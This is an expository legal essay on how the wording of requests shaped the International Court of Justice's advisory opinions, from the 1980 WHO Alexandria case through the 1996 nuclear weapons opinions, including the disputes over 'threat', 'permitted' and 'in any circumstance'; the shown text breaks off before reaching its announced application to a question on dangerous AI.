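# How the wording of questions shaped the International Court of Justice's advisory opinions on nuclear weapons and Kosovo, and what this means for a question on dangerous AI

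## How a question reaches the Court and how far the Court may change it

The International Court of Justice is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. It settles disputes between states by judgment and gives advisory opinions, which are non-binding answers to legal questions from United Nations bodies. States cannot request these opinions themselves. The requesting body chooses the wording of the question, which affects what the Court decides and what it leaves undecided. The best-known examples are the opinions on nuclear weapons (1996) and on Kosovo's declaration of independence (2010). The wording would matter again if the General Assembly asked the Court what states must do about dangerous AI.

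### Who may ask, and who writes the question

Article 96 of the United Nations Charter allows the General Assembly and the Security Council to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on "any legal question". Other UN organs, and specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization, need the Assembly's authorisation and may ask only about legal questions "arising within the scope of their activities". Under Article 65 of the Court's Statute, the treaty that sets out its powers, the Court "may" answer a legal question from any body authorised to ask. The Court's *Accordance with international law of the unilateral declaration of independence* (2010), usually called the Kosovo opinion, quotes both provisions at paragraphs 18 and 20.

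So a government that wants an opinion has to get one of these bodies to ask for it. It drafts a resolution containing the question and seeks votes, but the text may be amended before it passes. Sometimes the question passes unchanged. The United States wrote the two questions behind the International Court of Justice's *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951* (1980), and the World Health Assembly, the World Health Organization's plenary body, adopted them as written. A year later, a United Nations committee adopted another American question word for word, without a vote on the wording, as the Court's *Application for Review of Judgment No. 273* (1982) records at paragraph 15.

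Article 65 also requires the request to contain "an exact statement of the question". The requesting body's officials send it to The Hague with a dossier of background documents, typically including records of the debate. The Court then invites states and organisations to file written statements, and it usually holds hearings, but those taking part do not become parties to a case. In 1980 eight states filed statements, while the World Health Organization, which had asked the question, chose to make no arguments.

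An advisory opinion does not by itself bind anyone. Baripedia's *The consultative procedure* contrasts it with a judgment, which binds the states that are parties to it. An advisory opinion has only the authority that comes from being issued by the organisation's own court. A separate instrument can add binding force. For example, the statute of the United Nations Administrative Tribunal, which heard staff disputes, made the Court's opinions on the Tribunal's judgments conclusive. The opinion goes to the body that requested it, to help in its later work, and the Court does not control what that body does next.

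### The order in which the Court works

The International Court of Justice first considers whether it has jurisdiction. Paragraph 21 of its 1982 opinion sets out three conditions: an authorised body must make the request, the question must be a legal one, and the question must fall within the scope of that body's activities, unless the body is the General Assembly or the Security Council. The World Health Organization's 1993 request on nuclear weapons did not meet the third condition.

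The test for a legal question is easy to pass. In the Kosovo opinion the Court repeated a formula from 1975, that questions "framed in terms of law" that raise problems of international law can, by their nature, be answered on the basis of law. Some states objected that declaring independence is a political act governed only by a country's own constitution. The Court replied at paragraph 26 that the General Assembly had asked only about international law, so the Court could answer without examining any domestic legal system. A legal question remains legal even if the motives for asking it or the effects of answering it are political.

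The Court can decline a request even when it has jurisdiction, because Article 65 provides only that it "may" give an opinion. This discretion exists to protect its judicial integrity. The Court looks for "compelling reasons" to refuse and very rarely finds them. In the Kosovo proceedings, it rejected several that States had offered. Some argued that a single government wanted the opinion for its own ends, but the Court held that a sponsor's motives are irrelevant because the opinion goes to the Assembly, not the sponsor. Another objection was that the Assembly had not explained why it needed the opinion, and the Court replied that the Assembly judges for itself whether an opinion is useful. States also argued that an answer might do political harm, which the Court saw no basis to assess. The Security Council had been handling Kosovo for a decade, but the Court held that the Assembly may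 discuss matters that are also before the Council.

The 1982 case better shows how strong the reasons for refusing a request must be. The requesting committee had let Canada sit in place of Sierra Leone, contrary to the rules on its membership. It had also refused to hear the lawyer for the staff member whose award was being challenged, while the United States, which had brought the challenge, sat on the committee and argued its side. At paragraph 45 the Court conceded that such irregularities "could well be regarded as" compelling reasons to refuse. It answered anyway, partly because a refusal would have left a serious allegation against the Administrative Tribunal unresolved. A legal question from the General Assembly is therefore very likely to get an answer of some kind, and much of the dispute is over what the question means.

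Once the Court has settled what the question means, it identifies the rules of international law that bear on it and applies them. Changing the question can therefore bring in a body of law that the original wording left out, or drop one that it pointed to.

The opinion ends with the operative clause, which gives the Court's formal answer and is voted on point by point. In 1980 the judges voted 12 to 1 to accept the request, 12 to 1 on the answer to the first question and 11 to 2 on the second. The clause is short and relies on the reasoning before it; the 1980 clause refers to paragraph 49 for the duties it announces. Judges may then attach individual opinions, which are not the Court's answer but often show what the majority avoided or disagreed about. Nine of the thirteen judges did so in 1980.

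### What the Court may do to the words

The wording of a request "in principle" binds the Court when it gives its opinion. The Court stated this rule in a 1973 opinion and quoted it in 1982, just before departing from the terms of a question. Paragraph 50 of the Kosovo opinion lists the exceptions, citing one case for each. The Court has departed from the language of a question when it was not adequately formulated (1928) or when the background showed that the request did not reflect the "legal questions really in issue" (1980). It has also clarified unclear or vague questions before answering them (1982).

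The 1928 opinion came from the Permanent Court of International Justice, the present Court's predecessor under the League of Nations. *Interpretation of the Greco-Turkish Agreement of 1 December 1926* explains that Greece and Turkey had agreed in the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne on how to manage the transfer of their displaced populations, and that a Mixed Commission dealt with the resulting property questions. A dispute over how to carry out the treaty reached the Permanent Court. The opinion soon became an authority on drafting, and a 1932 case report, *Interpretation of the Greco-Turkish agreement of 1 December, 1926*, indexes it under the Court's power to alter the terms of a question. The 1980 opinion shows much more fully how this power works.

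### The Alexandria office, 1980

The World Health Organization had its Eastern Mediterranean office in Alexandria, Egypt. In May 1979, some months after the Camp David accords between Egypt and Israel, Arab member states began pressing to move the office out of Egypt. A year later a regional sub-committee voted 19 to 1, with Egypt against, to recommend moving it to Amman, Jordan. Egypt pointed to its 1951 agreement with the Organization. Under Section 37, either side could request a revision. The two sides would then consult, and if they reached no understanding within a year, either could end the agreement on two years' notice.

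Twenty Arab states then proposed a draft resolution to move the office to Amman as soon as possible. The United States proposed another, to put two questions to the Court before any decision. Opponents called this a manoeuvre to delay the move, but the American draft was adopted. The main question was whether the "negotiation and notice provisions of Section 37" applied if either party wanted the office out of Egypt. The second was what legal responsibilities the Organization and Egypt would have during the two years between notice and termination, if those provisions did apply.

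States disagreed about whether Section 37 of the agreement applied to moving the office. Those who thought it did not argued that the office had opened in 1949, before the agreement existed, and that the agreement dealt only with the office's privileges and immunities. They read "revise" to mean amending particular terms, which did not include moving out. Their opponents treated the opening of the office and the agreement as parts of one transaction, and read "revise" to include termination. They relied on the drafting history of a similar clause in the International Labour Organization's agreement with Switzerland.

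The Court set all this out and then declined to settle it, giving its reasons from paragraph 10 onward. The question was hypothetical in form, but the Court said that a legal rule "does not operate in a vacuum"; it applies to particular facts and alongside other rules. An answer confined to Section 37 could therefore be incomplete and could mislead the Organization about the law. A simple yes would have pointed to a year of talks and two years' notice, while a simple no might have looked like permission to leave at once.

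So at paragraph 35 the Court wrote a different question, asking which legal principles and rules governed the conditions and the manner in which a transfer from Egypt could take place. The Court called this the question that the World Health Assembly had really been considering and cited the Assembly's own record: the preamble of the resolution, which mentioned "differing views" among members, the debates, and the remarks of the Organization's legal director, who had told delegates that general principles of international law might also apply. At paragraph 42 the Court added that the emphasis on Section 37 "distorts in some measure" the legal framework.

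To answer the new question, the Court looked beyond Section 37 to the relationship between an international organization and its host state, the terms of other host agreements, and Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires at least twelve months' notice where a right to leave a treaty is only implied. From these it drew three duties. Egypt and the Organization had to consult in good faith about the conditions of any transfer. If the move went ahead, they had to negotiate an orderly transfer that did as little harm as possible to the Organization's work and Egypt's interests. Whichever side wanted the move had to give reasonable notice. The Court did not specify a notice period, and it treated Section 37, the whole subject of the original question, as one of several "indications" of what might be reasonable.

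The conditional question began with "If so", which made it depend on a yes that the Court never gave. The Court still answered it, but replaced the "two-year period" in the question with a "transitional period" of no fixed length.

Judge Morozov of the Soviet Union dissented. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the case, he thought the majority had turned the Organization's questions into its own, which was incompatible with the judicial function. He also read the majority's silence on whether Section 37 applied as a tacit admission that it did not. He had a point about the silence, because the operative clause does not settle whether the section covers a transfer. Still, the Assembly had to decide on a move, and the duties in paragraph 49 were more useful for that than a ruling on the word "revise" would have been. In effect, the Court took a question about whether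 one clause applied and answered a question about the two sides' obligations.

### The vague question of 1982

Ivor Mortished, an Irish translator, retired from the United Nations in Geneva in April 1980. Staff in his position had been able to collect a repatriation grant without proving that they had left the country where they last worked. The General Assembly required such proof from January 1980. The Administrative Tribunal held that Mortished had an acquired right under the earlier rules and awarded him compensation equal to the grant. The United States objected and drafted the question that the review committee sent to the Court. The question was whether the Tribunal was "warranted" in determining that the Assembly's resolution "could not be given immediate effect".

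At paragraph 46 the Court called this question "infelicitously expressed and vague". Worse, as it explained at paragraph 55, the Tribunal had not made the determination that the question attributed to it. The Tribunal had found that Mortished suffered a loss precisely because the Secretary-General had put the resolution into effect at once. The Court could have answered correctly by saying only that, but the answer would have been useless to the committee.

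The International Court of Justice considered whether to answer the question as put, decline to answer, or identify the question's real meaning and answer that. It chose the third option. It concluded that the real question was whether the award had denied full effect to the Assembly's decisions, and so rested on an error about the Charter or went beyond the Tribunal's powers. The committee had voted on those two grounds of objection before adopting the American text, but the text mentioned neither. Rewording a question does not widen what the requesting body is entitled to ask. The Tribunal's statute listed the only grounds on which the committee could seek an opinion, so the Court could answer the question it had identified only if that question fell within them.

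### Reformulating, clarifying and reading narrowly

Paragraph 50 of the Kosovo opinion sorts the earlier cases more neatly than their wording supports. It cites the 1982 opinion as an example of clarifying a question, but in 1982 the Court said it was searching for the questions really in issue, as it had in 1980. Paragraph 50 also treats the 1928 case as an example of bad drafting, whereas the 1980 opinion had cited it as an example of that same search. It is probably more useful to look at what the Court does to a question than at the label it uses.

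The Alexandria case illustrates the difference between clarifying a question, reading it narrowly and reformulating it. Had the Court clarified the question, it would have decided what "applicable" meant, perhaps by asking whether Section 37 covered a complete departure as well as an amendment, and then answered the Organization's own question yes or no. Had it read the question narrowly, it would have ruled on Section 37 and said nothing about good faith or reasonable notice, because nobody had asked about them. Instead, the Court reformulated the question, and its operative clause answered the new one. A narrow reading is easy to overlook because it leaves the wording unchanged, but it can remove as much from an opinion as reformulation adds.

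A drafter cannot reliably predict from the precedents how the Court will treat a question's wording. In 1980 the Court said that, to remain faithful to its judicial character, it "must ascertain" the legal questions really in issue. In 2010 it recalled only that it had departed from the wording "in some previous cases", and it left the Kosovo question as the Assembly had written it.

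## The World Health Organization's 1993 question on the use of nuclear weapons

The World Health Organization asked the International Court of Justice about nuclear weapons before the General Assembly did. The World Health Assembly adopted the question on 14 May 1993, in resolution WHA46.40. The Court refused to answer it on 8 July 1996, by eleven votes to three. According to a later legal text in the case-law collection of IHRDA, an African human rights institute, this is the only request that the present Court has refused.

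### The question and its sponsors

Paragraph 1 of the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) sets out the question, which begins "In view of the health and environmental effects" and asks whether a state would breach "its obligations under international law including the WHO Constitution" by using nuclear weapons in war or another armed conflict.

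The opening phrase refers to the Organization's own subject only as background. The Court had to decide whether a state would break international law by using the weapons. This is a legality question, meaning one about whether international law permits or prohibits an act. Although the word "obligations" appears, the Court was not asked what those obligations are. The closing words mention the Organization's founding treaty, its Constitution, but "including" makes it a small part of the law at issue. Nothing in the question concerns what the Organization itself should do.

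The drafters tried to connect health with legality in the preamble. They wrote that no health service could do much to relieve the effects of even one nuclear weapon, so "primary prevention" was the only appropriate response. In practice, this meant preventing nuclear war. They argued that prevention required clarity about whether using the weapons was legal, which member states had disagreed about for 48 years.

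This reasoning also helps explain why the campaigners, known as the World Court Project, went to a health agency. According to PNND, a network of parliamentarians working for nuclear disarmament, three groups launched the project in Geneva in 1992: the International Peace Bureau, the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms, and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) traces the General Assembly's later question to the same campaign. A 1948 agreement with the United Nations already allowed the World Health Organization to request advisory opinions. The organization had also published reports on the effects of nuclear war in 1983 and 1987, so it already had the medical evidence.

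*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (1996) recounts that Vanuatu, Ecuador, Panama and Mexico proposed the request for an advisory opinion. Vanuatu described leukaemia, miscarriages and contaminated food, which it attributed to nuclear activity in the Pacific since the 1950s. Britain, the United States, France and Russia objected that the matter was outside the Organization's responsibilities.

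Before the vote, the Organization's legal counsel told delegates that the health effects of nuclear weapons fell "squarely within the mandate". He said the World Health Assembly could also consider whether using them would violate the Organization's Constitution, but that the lawfulness of their use was not normally a matter for the Organization, so it could not normally refer that issue to the Court. The draft question combined that issue with the constitutional one, which he thought permissible. Delegates adopted it anyway by secret ballot, with 73 votes in favor, 40 against and 10 abstentions.

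### Why the Court refused

The International Court of Justice readily found that the first two conditions for jurisdiction were met. The 1948 agreement authorised the Organization to request opinions, and whether states' conduct would breach their obligations was a legal question. Jurisdiction therefore depended on whether the question fell within the scope of the Organization's activities.

To decide whether the Organization could ask the question, the Court interpreted the Organization's Constitution as a treaty, taking account of the treaty's purpose and the Organization's practice. Article 2 lists 22 functions, and the Court observed at paragraph 20 that none of them expressly mentions the legality of hazardous activities or depends on it. At paragraph 21 it accepted that the Organization may deal with the effects of nuclear weapons on health, and may take preventive measures to protect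 people in case someone uses them. But those effects, and the treatment victims need, are the same whether or not the use is lawful. The Court concluded at paragraph 22 that the question lacked "a sufficient connection" with the Organization's functions, and that mentioning health effects in the question did not create one.

The sponsors' argument about prevention was harder to dismiss, since preventing disease is part of a health agency's work. The Court replied by citing the Organization's own 1987 report, in which experts had called the prevention of nuclear war the only approach to treating its effects, but had added that it was not for them to outline the political steps. They thought the Organization could contribute by spreading information and expanding cooperation on health. In paragraph 24, the Court held that the Organization could take only preventive measures that fell within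 its listed functions.

The Court supported this reading with the "principle of speciality". States have general powers under international law, whereas an international organisation has only the powers its members give it and the implied powers it needs for its work. The Court did not think that a mandate for health implied a power to address the legality of weapons. It also pointed to the division of work within the United Nations system, which leaves the use of force and disarmament to the United Nations itself. If an agency could ask about any weapon that affected its objectives, the limit on its questions would rule out very little. The Food and Agriculture Organization, for example, could ask about any weapon that ruined crops.

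The Court rejected several arguments in support of the request. The Organization's earlier reports and resolutions dealt with the effects of nuclear weapons, so they established no practice of addressing legality. The majority vote in the World Health Assembly showed that delegates had followed the procedure, but not that they had the power to ask the question. The Court treated the General Assembly's welcome of the request in December 1994 as political support, not as a ruling on the Organization's competence. At paragraph 28, it also rejected the words "including the WHO Constitution" as a separate basis for an answer, because the Organization could not seek an interpretation of its Constitution on matters outside its functions.

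The Court lacked jurisdiction, so it did not consider whether to use its discretion to refuse the request. The states that opposed the request prevailed because it failed to meet a condition that the Court cannot waive.

The Organization did little to defend its request. At the hearings, its counsel emphasised its neutrality. When a judge asked whether member states could still challenge its right to ask the question, the Organization replied that nothing seemed to prevent them. Weeramantry expressed "some unease" about this. By his count, only nine of the 189 member states had contested the Organization's competence before the Court.

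The Court's refusal left the Organization free to study nuclear war. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly voted 86 to 14, with 28 abstentions, for an updated study of its effects on health, according to IPPNW's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025). *The WHO Resolution on the Effects of Nuclear War on Public Health* reports that Britain, which had said in 1993 that the Organization lacked competence to go to the Court, complained in 2025 mainly of cost and duplication.

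### The case against the refusal

Judges Weeramantry, Shahabuddeen and Koroma dissented. Weeramantry thought the majority had overlooked how carefully the Organization had drafted its question. Unlike the General Assembly, it had asked only about use in armed conflict, not about threats. He took the question to be about states' obligations regarding health, the environment and the Organization's Constitution. He said the Court should have examined those obligations before deciding whether they fell within the Organization's field, but it had examined none of them.

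He also disputed the claim that legality makes no difference to a health agency's work. He argued that if a drug causes cancer, the agency needs to know whether it is legal, because a legal drug will be easier to obtain. He recognised that a government might use nuclear weapons illegally, but thought a court must assume that states will obey the law. The analogy is not very convincing. The legal status of a drug helps a planner estimate how many people will take it, but a ruling against nuclear weapons would hardly justify preparing fewer beds for burn victims. Legality matters more to prevention, since a clear prohibition might deter some use, but the majority had assigned such prevention to the United Nations.

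*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) made a narrower and probably stronger argument. The judge agreed that the Organization's duty to respond to a disaster does not depend on whether the cause was lawful. But he understood the Organization to be asking whether the use of nuclear weapons would breach a member's obligations under its Constitution, and international law was relevant only to that extent. An organisation has good reason to ask what its members owe it, because it may be able to take remedial measures if a member obstructs its work by breaching its Constitution.

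Shahabuddeen then argued that the majority had in effect answered the question. He reasoned that if members had a constitutional duty not to use such weapons, the Organization would have some competence to ask about a breach, so finding no competence implied that there was no duty and amounted to answering "no". This does not strictly follow, because a treaty could bind an organisation's members without allowing the organisation to ask the Court about breaches. That would be odd in an organisation's own constitution, however, and the Court's explanation at paragraph 28 is a single sentence.

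Judge Koroma (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, argued that the majority had misread the question. The Organization had asked about obligations, he wrote, but the majority treated this as a question about legality, which it then found to be outside the Organization's competence. He quoted at length from the 1982 opinion, in which the Court had criticised a vague question and irregular procedure but still answered. He thought the Organization deserved similar treatment.

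In 1982 the Court looked for a meaning that fell within the committee's power to ask. In 1996 it instead decided that the Organization was "essentially" asking about the legality of nuclear weapons in general, which fell outside the Organization's power. This was a fair reading of "international law including the WHO Constitution", but Shahabuddeen had shown that the question could be read more narrowly. Koroma's remedy would still have worked only if the reformulated question fell within the Organization's functions, and the majority doubted that even the constitutional part did.

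In *The Competence of International Organizations and the Advisory Jurisdiction*, the international lawyer Dapo Akande (1998) criticised the majority's view of those functions. He argued that an organisation's implied powers cover actions that aim to fulfil its purposes and would promote its effectiveness. The majority had instead asked whether competence over legality was "a necessary implication" of the Constitution. Under Akande's test, the Organization would only have to show that an answer would help it protect health.

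His criticism also applies beyond nuclear weapons. The majority said that the legality of whatever damages health is "essentially immaterial" to the measures the Organization must take. Taken literally, this would prevent the Organization from asking whether a state may lawfully export toxic waste. Yet the Court also noted, without disapproval, that the Organization had helped to draw up an international code on moving radioactive waste across borders. An agency that may help to write rules on a hazard has an interest in knowing what the existing rules require. Akande's test takes better account of that interest, but it does less to address the Court's concern about agencies taking up each other's work, because almost any war harms health and an opinion on its legality might always be of some help to a health agency.

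### Whether other wording could have saved the request

If the drafters had followed their counsel's advice and asked only whether a member state would breach the WHO Constitution by using nuclear weapons, the question would not have referred to international law in general, and Shahabuddeen would have accepted it. The majority would probably still have refused to answer it, because paragraph 28 rules out constitutional questions on matters outside the Organization's functions. If the Court had answered, it might well have said no, because Article 2 lists the Organization's functions and it is hard to find a ban on weapons among them. The sponsors might have found that answer worse than a refusal.

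The drafters would have had a much better chance of getting an answer if they had asked what responsibilities the Organization has, under its Constitution, in preparing for and responding to the health effects of nuclear weapons. Paragraph 21 of the Court's opinion places those effects within the Organization's field. The Court also quoted its 1980 remark that an organization may particularly need an opinion when the interpretation of its constitution is at issue.

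The drafters would still have had to avoid asking which body should lead the response, because the 1948 agreement does not let the Organization ask the Court about its relations with the United Nations or other agencies. The Court could have given useful guidance on training, planning and public information. It might also have pointed out that the Constitution provides for emergency aid only "upon the request or acceptance of Governments". But it would not have needed to decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons, because on the majority's reasoning the Organization's tasks are the same either way.

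The Organization could also have asked an obligations question, one about what international law requires states to do. It might have asked what its members must do to help it after a nuclear attack, such as sharing radiation data or admitting medical teams. This would have resembled the Alexandria case, in which the Court set out what Egypt and the Organization owed each other. The majority said that contaminated areas might prevent the Organization from delivering its services, but that this did not bring the legality of nuclear weapons within the Organization's field. A question about cooperation would not depend on the legality of the weapons, so it could probably have survived that objection. An agency can meet the test, as the International Labour Organization did in 2026 with its question on the right to strike.

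These rewordings would have secured an answer by leaving out the issue that the sponsors most wanted to settle. To settle it, they needed a different body to make the request. The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), issued on the same day as the refusal, held that the General Assembly could ask about nuclear weapons because its work covers disarmament and the use of force. Malaysia had already told the Court that the dispute over the World Health Organization's competence was moot, since the General Assembly had asked its own question.

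## The General Assembly's 1994 question on the "threat or use" of nuclear weapons

The General Assembly put its own question about nuclear weapons to the International Court of Justice on 15 December 1994, in resolution 49/75 K. The English text asks whether the "threat or use of nuclear weapons" is "in any circumstance permitted under international ...". The Court also prints a French version, which asks whether international law permits states to threaten or use these weapons "en toute circonstance". That phrase normally translates as "in all circumstances", which differs slightly from the English text's "in any circumstance".

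This question is purely about legality. It specifies no state, type of weapon or conflict, and it covers attackers and defenders alike. The Court answered on 8 July 1996, the same day that it refused the World Health Organization's request. It found that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether a state might lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, with its own survival at stake.

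### Where the question came from

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Oda* (Oda, 1996) traces the request through the General Assembly's records. Oda was the only judge who voted against answering it, and he wanted to show that the request was bad, so his account is not neutral. But his dates and vote counts come from United Nations documents.

Indonesia introduced a first draft on 9 November 1993 on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states outside the Cold War alliances. Ten days later the sponsors gave up on a vote for that year, without saying why. The Movement's ministers met in Cairo in mid-1994 and decided to try again. In November Indonesia introduced a nearly identical text in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee.

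Delegates there argued about whether to go to the Court. Malaysia thought an opinion could provide "the legal and moral parameters" for disarmament. France called the question purely political, and Britain warned that the draft might look like an attempt to put pressure on the Court. Morocco said that agreement within the Movement had "seriously eroded" and asked the committee to take no action, but its motion failed by 67 votes to 45. The full Assembly then adopted the resolution by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, so the 78 supporters were outnumbered by the 81 states that voted against or abstained. France, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, and China did not vote. Even Vanuatu, which had argued for the World Health Organization's request a year earlier, abstained.

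In paragraph 16 of its opinion, the Court declined to consider the politics behind the request or the split vote. It later also disregarded the sponsor's motives in the Kosovo case.

Oda attributed the Assembly's request largely to campaigners. Every year since 1982 the Assembly had called for negotiations on a convention against the use of nuclear weapons, but the negotiating body in Geneva had never started them. He thought the groups in the World Court Project turned to the Court because those calls had failed. Guillaume (1996), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume*, added that the Court and its judges had received thousands of letters inspired by the campaign. He was certain that this pressure had not influenced the judges' deliberations. It did make him wonder how to regard the requests, but he still voted to answer.

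### Why the drafters added "threat"

The World Health Organization had asked only about the use of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly's early declarations, in 1961 and 1978, also mentioned only use. Oda found that "threat of use" first appeared in a 1980 resolution, which India introduced without explaining the addition. In 1982 India proposed a draft convention whose parties would promise "not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances". The Assembly attached that draft to a resolution every year from then on, and Oda thought the drafters of the 1994 question had more or less copied it. In 1994 no delegate in the First Committee asked what a "threat" was, or what "any circumstance" covered.

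The records give no reason for the word "threat". Habit may explain most of it, but the word order also changed. The older resolutions use "use or threat of use", while the 1994 question uses "threat or use", the order in Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which requires states to refrain from the "threat or use of force". The preamble of resolution 49/75 K cites that duty, so the drafters probably wanted the question to match the Charter. Oda suspected that some sponsors wanted the Court to declare the weapons themselves illegal, since a "threat of nuclear weapons", unlike a "threat of use", might include merely owning or producing them.

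Whatever the drafters intended, the word "threat" greatly widened the question by extending it to the policy of deterrence. No state was using nuclear weapons in 1994, but several relied every day on the possibility that they might.

The preamble also shows what answer the sponsors hoped for. It lists seven earlier resolutions in which the Assembly had declared that using nuclear weapons would violate the Charter and be a crime against humanity. Oda took this to mean that the request was not a real question. He argued that nobody expected the Court to reply that nuclear weapons were lawful in any circumstance, so the Assembly was asking it to endorse a "legal axiom". He seems right about the sponsors' hopes, but a body that hopes for a particular answer can still ask a genuine legal question, and the sponsors did not get the answer they wanted.

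### The six points of the reply

Before it considered the question's wording, the International Court of Justice rejected several reasons for refusing to answer, including an objection that the question was too vague and abstract. It warned at paragraph 19 that agreeing to answer did not mean it would be able to give "a complete answer". The operative clause, at paragraph 105, records the decision to answer and then sets out six lettered points.

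| Point | What the Court found | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Court will answer | 13–1 |
| A | No custom or treaty specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| B | No custom or treaty comprehensively and universally prohibits their threat or use as such | 11–3 |
| C | A nuclear threat or use of force that is contrary to Article 2(4) of the Charter and fails to meet all the requirements of Article 51, on self-defence, is unlawful | Unanimous |
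| D | A threat or use should also comply with the law of armed conflict and with treaties and undertakings on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| E | A threat or use would generally break the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot decide about extreme self-defence when a state's survival is at stake | 7–7, with the President's casting vote in favour |
| F | There is an obligation to pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

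*Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* points out that all fourteen judges attached an individual opinion of some kind. In *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, Bedjaoui explained that he rarely wrote one but did so here because the adoption of point E by his casting vote was exceptional.

The question's closing words, "under international law", let states draw on almost any treaty. Some relied on the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, others on the Genocide Convention or on environmental agreements. The Court considered these arguments at paragraphs 24 to 33 and found that none settled the matter. Whether a killing in war is arbitrary depends on the law of armed conflict. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group as such, which a court could find only by examining the particular case. The Court also did not believe that states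 had meant the environmental treaties to take away the right of self-defence. It therefore relied mainly on the Charter's rules on force, the law of armed conflict, and the treaties that deal with nuclear weapons.

At paragraph 29, the Court confirmed in passing that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states. This did little to answer the nuclear question, but it recognised the duty to prevent transboundary harm as part of international law. That duty matters again in the 2023 climate request.

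### "Permitted"

The word "permitted" caused the sharpest dispute over the wording because it seemed to settle the burden of proof in advance. Some states argued that it implied nuclear weapons would be lawful only if a treaty or custom authorised them. They objected that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, and relied on a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice.

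That case arose from a collision at sea between a French steamer, the *Lotus*, and a Turkish ship. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, and France argued that Turkey needed a rule entitling it to do so. The Permanent Court held that the absence of a rule against the prosecution was enough. It reasoned that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed, and that international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion", limited only in certain cases by prohibitions. Lawyers have drawn from this the *Lotus* presumption that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. If this presumption applies to nuclear weapons, their opponents have to find a prohibition, and if they find none, the weapons are lawful.

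The same states also cited the Court's 1986 judgment in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, in which the Court said that no rules limit a state's level of armaments except those it has accepted. Their opponents replied that the 1986 remark was about owning weapons, not using them, and that the *Lotus* judgment dealt with very different circumstances. One suggestion was that the Court read "prohibited" in place of "permitted".

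The Court did not take up that suggestion or rule on the *Lotus* presumption. At paragraph 22 it found the argument about "permitted" and the burden of proof "without particular significance" for the case, because the nuclear-weapon states appearing before it accepted, or at least did not dispute, that international law, and humanitarian law in particular, restricted their freedom to act.

This reply is only partly convincing. A presumption matters when the agreed rules do not settle a question, so it does not help much to say that everyone agrees there are some rules. In point E, humanitarian law did not give the Court a complete answer.

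The Court returned to the issue in paragraph 52 without mentioning the dispute. It found that no rule specifically authorises the use of nuclear weapons, but also that no rule makes the legality of any weapon depend on such an authorisation, because states outlaw weapons by prohibiting them. The Court then looked for a prohibition, as the critics of "permitted" had wanted.

The Court looked first at treaties. It found that the bans on poison and poisonous gases of 1899, 1907 and 1925 did not cover nuclear weapons, because states had always understood those bans to apply to weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. States had banned biological and chemical weapons through specific conventions, but had no such convention for nuclear weapons. Treaties creating nuclear-free zones in Latin America and the South Pacific pointed towards a future ban but did not amount to one. The nuclear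 powers had attached conditions to their promises under these treaties. Britain, for instance, had said that it could reconsider its promise not to use nuclear weapons against a Latin American party if that party committed aggression with the support of a nuclear power.

Customary law contained no prohibition either. Custom requires a general practice that states follow because they believe the law demands it. No state had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but states disagreed deeply about why. Opponents of the weapons argued that states were obeying a legal rule. The nuclear powers replied that the circumstances that might justify using them had fortunately never arisen. The Assembly resolutions listed in the preamble did not prove that such a rule existed, because many states had voted against them or abstained.

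Point A therefore answers the word "permitted", and point B answers the word "prohibited", which some states would have preferred. Shahabuddeen, who dissented in this case too, remarked that both points are steps in the reasoning rather than proper answers. A government cannot tell whether it may use a weapon just from knowing that nobody has specifically authorised it or banned it by name, because more general rules may still forbid it.

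Shahabuddeen also took "permitted" more seriously than the majority did. He argued that the judges of 1927 were deciding about a collision, and that international society would have carried on whichever way they ruled. They had not considered an act that could destroy every state, including the one committing it. He thought a state would need positive authority for such an act, and he found none. He compared the rival view to a story in Herodotus, in which King Cambyses of Persia asked his judges whether he could marry his sister. They replied that they knew of no law allowing it, but that there was certainly a law allowing the king to do as he pleased.

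His argument works best for an all-out nuclear war. It is weaker for a single small weapon used at sea. To cover that case, he had to say that every use carries some risk of annihilation, a factual claim that several states disputed. But paragraph 52 does not really refute his argument, because it describes how states have outlawed weapons so far, and none of those weapons threatened the existence of all states.

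### "In any circumstance"

This phrase was clear enough in India's draft convention, where a state that promised not to use nuclear weapons "under any circumstances" promised never to use them. It became ambiguous when the drafters moved it into a question about permission. The English text asks whether the law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in even one circumstance, so a "no" would mean a total ban. The French text asks whether the law permits this in every circumstance. Nobody claimed that it did, since an aggressor's nuclear attack is plainly illegal, so a "no" to the French question would mean very little.

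Someone raised this in the proceedings, arguing that a question about "every circumstance" would inevitably invite a simple "no". The Court declined to choose between the texts. It said in paragraph 20 that the question's "real objective is clear", namely to establish whether threatening or using nuclear weapons is legal. The Court had cited debates to support its reading in the Alexandria case, but it cited none here. If Oda read the records correctly, nobody had discussed the wording, so the debates would not have supported the Court's reading. He also noted that the sponsors had drafted the question in English and that French-speaking delegates had not queried the translation.

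Oda thought that the Court had reformulated the question openly at paragraph 20, and then again without saying so. In his view, the second version asked when it is lawful to threaten or use nuclear weapons if international law does not ban them completely. This describes the later part of the opinion quite well. After finding no specific ban, the Court asked whether humanitarian law, the body of rules that protects people in war, ruled out every use. In paragraph 78, it identified two main principles. States must never attack civilians, and so must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. They must also not cause unnecessary suffering to combatants.

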